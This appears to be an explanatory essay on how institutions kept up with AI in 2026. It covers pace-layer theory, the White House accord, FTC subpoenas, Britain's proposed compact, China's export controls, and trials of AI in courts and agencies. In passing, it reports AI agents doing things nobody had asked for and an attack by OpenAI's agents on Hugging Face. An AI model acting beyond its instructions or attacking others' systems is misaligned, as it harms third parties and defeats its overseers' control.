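Opinion in the United States has turned against the pace of AI. In an AP-NORC poll cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Parekh cites another poll in which 61% of likely voters opposed building data centres for AI.

In *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support* (July 2026), Drew Breunig, who writes about data and AI, sorts the AI industry into 14 "pace layers", ordered by how fast they normally change. Prompts change within days and AI models within months or years, while organizations, governance and universities move more slowly. Data centres and energy production sit near the bottom. A data centre would normally take decades from proposal to completion, he writes, but investors are cutting that to years. Data centres are therefore moving faster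 than the institutions above them, and he links much of the backlash to this.

He also thinks the fast layers have lost contact with the slow ones. Companies that train models get plenty of feedback from prompts, tools and apps, but little from organizations and universities, which change too slowly to provide it. As a result, a visitor to an AI engineering conference can leave believing that everyone is automating entire businesses, while people elsewhere wonder what the data centres are for.

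Breunig drew up his explanation from notes after ten days of conferences, and he offers no data to separate it from others. People may oppose a data centre because they fear higher electricity bills, noise or the loss of their jobs, even if it is built slowly. Breunig also puts data centres below governance, while Brand puts infrastructure above it. This difference matters because, in Breunig's order, governance would be trying to restrain a layer that should restrain it.

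Local opposition stopped data-centre projects in early 2026, which shows that culture can still constrain AI where it needs land and a permit. However, companies can often build in another county or country, and a better algorithm needs no permit. Brand hoped in 2000 that tired customers would slow technology by losing interest. So far, people have objected to AI as voters and neighbours but used it more and more at work, so money has kept coming into the industry.

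Breunig adds that friction between layers slows the upper one and speeds up the lower one. If he is right, the backlash could speed up legislators as well as slow down builders. Brand would see danger in hurrying legislators too, because he thinks sudden changes in governance cause catastrophes.

### What governments did in 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Each agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new legal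 requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

In early December the White House added deadlines to the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January. The commitment for their board committees is weaker, as they "will aim to" meet by 31 January. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord has no penalty for missing them. The companies also choose and pay their own auditors, as banks did with the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008.

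The accord followed a voluntary scheme from June that lets officials examine powerful models before release. Trump has since created a Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate federal policy and is due to report within 120 days of its October launch (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long, and the Commission also intends to question executives under oath (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The companies have to answer, but there is no evidence so far that either has changed a model as a result. The Commission can also sue over deceptive practices, which could in principle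 include publicly promising an outside audit and then skipping it. That would give the accord some legal force.

Britain has mostly offered plans. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. Its four parts are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and public benefit. Burnham only asks companies to be transparent in the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He admits that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

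Burnham was acting on technical advice from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had told him that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though this was highly uncertain. Its American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). According to the same report, Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. An agreement that binds the largest AI companies therefore looks unlikely soon.

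China's draft export controls would be stricter if they took effect. They cover 23 AI technologies, including core technology for models that were trained on sensitive data and either have at least two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns) or rank among the world's top ten. Running such a model abroad would count as exporting it, although open-source technology would be exempt (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). Foreign customers could still use a model over the internet through a programming interface (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). A separate rule requiring companies to register exports took effect on 16 October (EconoTimes, *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026)). China's commerce ministry says it wants AI to remain under human control, but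 the controls apply to exports and don't limit how fast Chinese companies develop AI.

| Action | Binding? | Known effect on companies by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's freeway ban on Waymo | Yes | Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips |
| Pentagon's order against Anthropic | Yes | Contractors had to stop using Claude in defence work; Anthropic kept its limits |
| US subpoenas | Yes | OpenAI and Anthropic must hand over records |
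| China's registration rule | Yes | Companies must register exports |
| China's draft export list | Not yet | None |
| White House accord | No | Six companies promised teams and auditors |
| Manchester Compact | No | None |

The two actions that most clearly changed what companies did came from California and the Pentagon. California controls its roads and the Pentagon controls its contracts, so each could withhold something a company wanted. Neither action slowed the development of more powerful models. Companies have at times slowed development themselves, usually after something alarmed them. Parekh reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, while it and others investigated tens of thousands of cases of AI agents doing things nobody had asked for.

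Europe has binding law but few people to apply it. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 staff, according to Parekh. The EU's AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

Kornbluh, a former American ambassador, wants Congress to replace voluntary promises with duties, enforced by an expert agency with its own funding. Her most useful idea for Brand's problem is to write default rules into the law that take effect if the agency misses a deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. The defaults would let a slow institution act on time even when it couldn't agree on anything better. She also points out that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to those agencies' reading of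 the law. These changes weren't caused by AI, but they have taken some independence and expertise out of American governance.

### AI inside courts and agencies

AI might also strengthen slow institutions by helping them read, draft and decide faster. So far it has worked best on narrow clerical tasks. In 2025 the British government tested Consult, a tool that sorts public comments on proposed rules into themes. On more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, it produced nearly the same results as officials did by hand. The government estimated that similar tools could save about 75,000 days of work a year.

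Saving time on a task doesn't always make an organization faster. In a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, 20,000 British civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial, it found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City records to simulate bail decisions by an algorithm. The algorithm could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants before trial with no increase in crime. Effects in actual courts have been much smaller. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the judges released slightly more defendants at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practices. In a randomized trial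 in Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues showed a judge risk scores in some cases but not others, and the scores made little difference to the judge's decisions.

The judges damped the change, as Brand would predict, but this time the change was meant to improve the slow institution. These trials all used much weaker AI than courts could buy in 2026, so they are better evidence about judges than about what AI can do. Courts have had trouble with newer tools too. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings with serious errors after staff members had used AI to help draft them.

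Regulators might gain more, because they can inspect only a small fraction of what they oversee. Miyuki Hino and colleagues estimated in *Machine learning for environmental monitoring* (2018) that if inspectors chose American factories and treatment plants by predicted risk, they could find over seven times as many water-pollution violations with the same number of inspections. Like the New York result, this estimate was calculated from past records. If a regulator achieved even part of that gain, AI would help it oversee an industry that grows faster than its staff of inspectors.

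An institution that automates its decisions can also make mistakes faster. From 2015, Australia's government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to accuse hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. It used simple averages of their income, not AI, and many of the debts didn't exist. The system sped up accusations without speeding up appeals, and the government took about four years to admit that the method was unlawful.

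Besides processing documents, AI may help people agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system that drafts a shared statement from a group's differing opinions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants were British volunteers discussing public questions, and they had little to lose by agreeing.

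Lobbyists and companies can use AI too. In 2017, before modern chatbots existed, an American regulator received 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. AI can produce more convincing fakes, so an agency may need AI just to process the comments it receives.

Faster drafting also does little to help when disagreement causes the delay. In April 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety testing of AI models. Five months later it was still on hold, along with dozens of others, and the chairman of the responsible House committee expected no vote on AI legislation until 2027.
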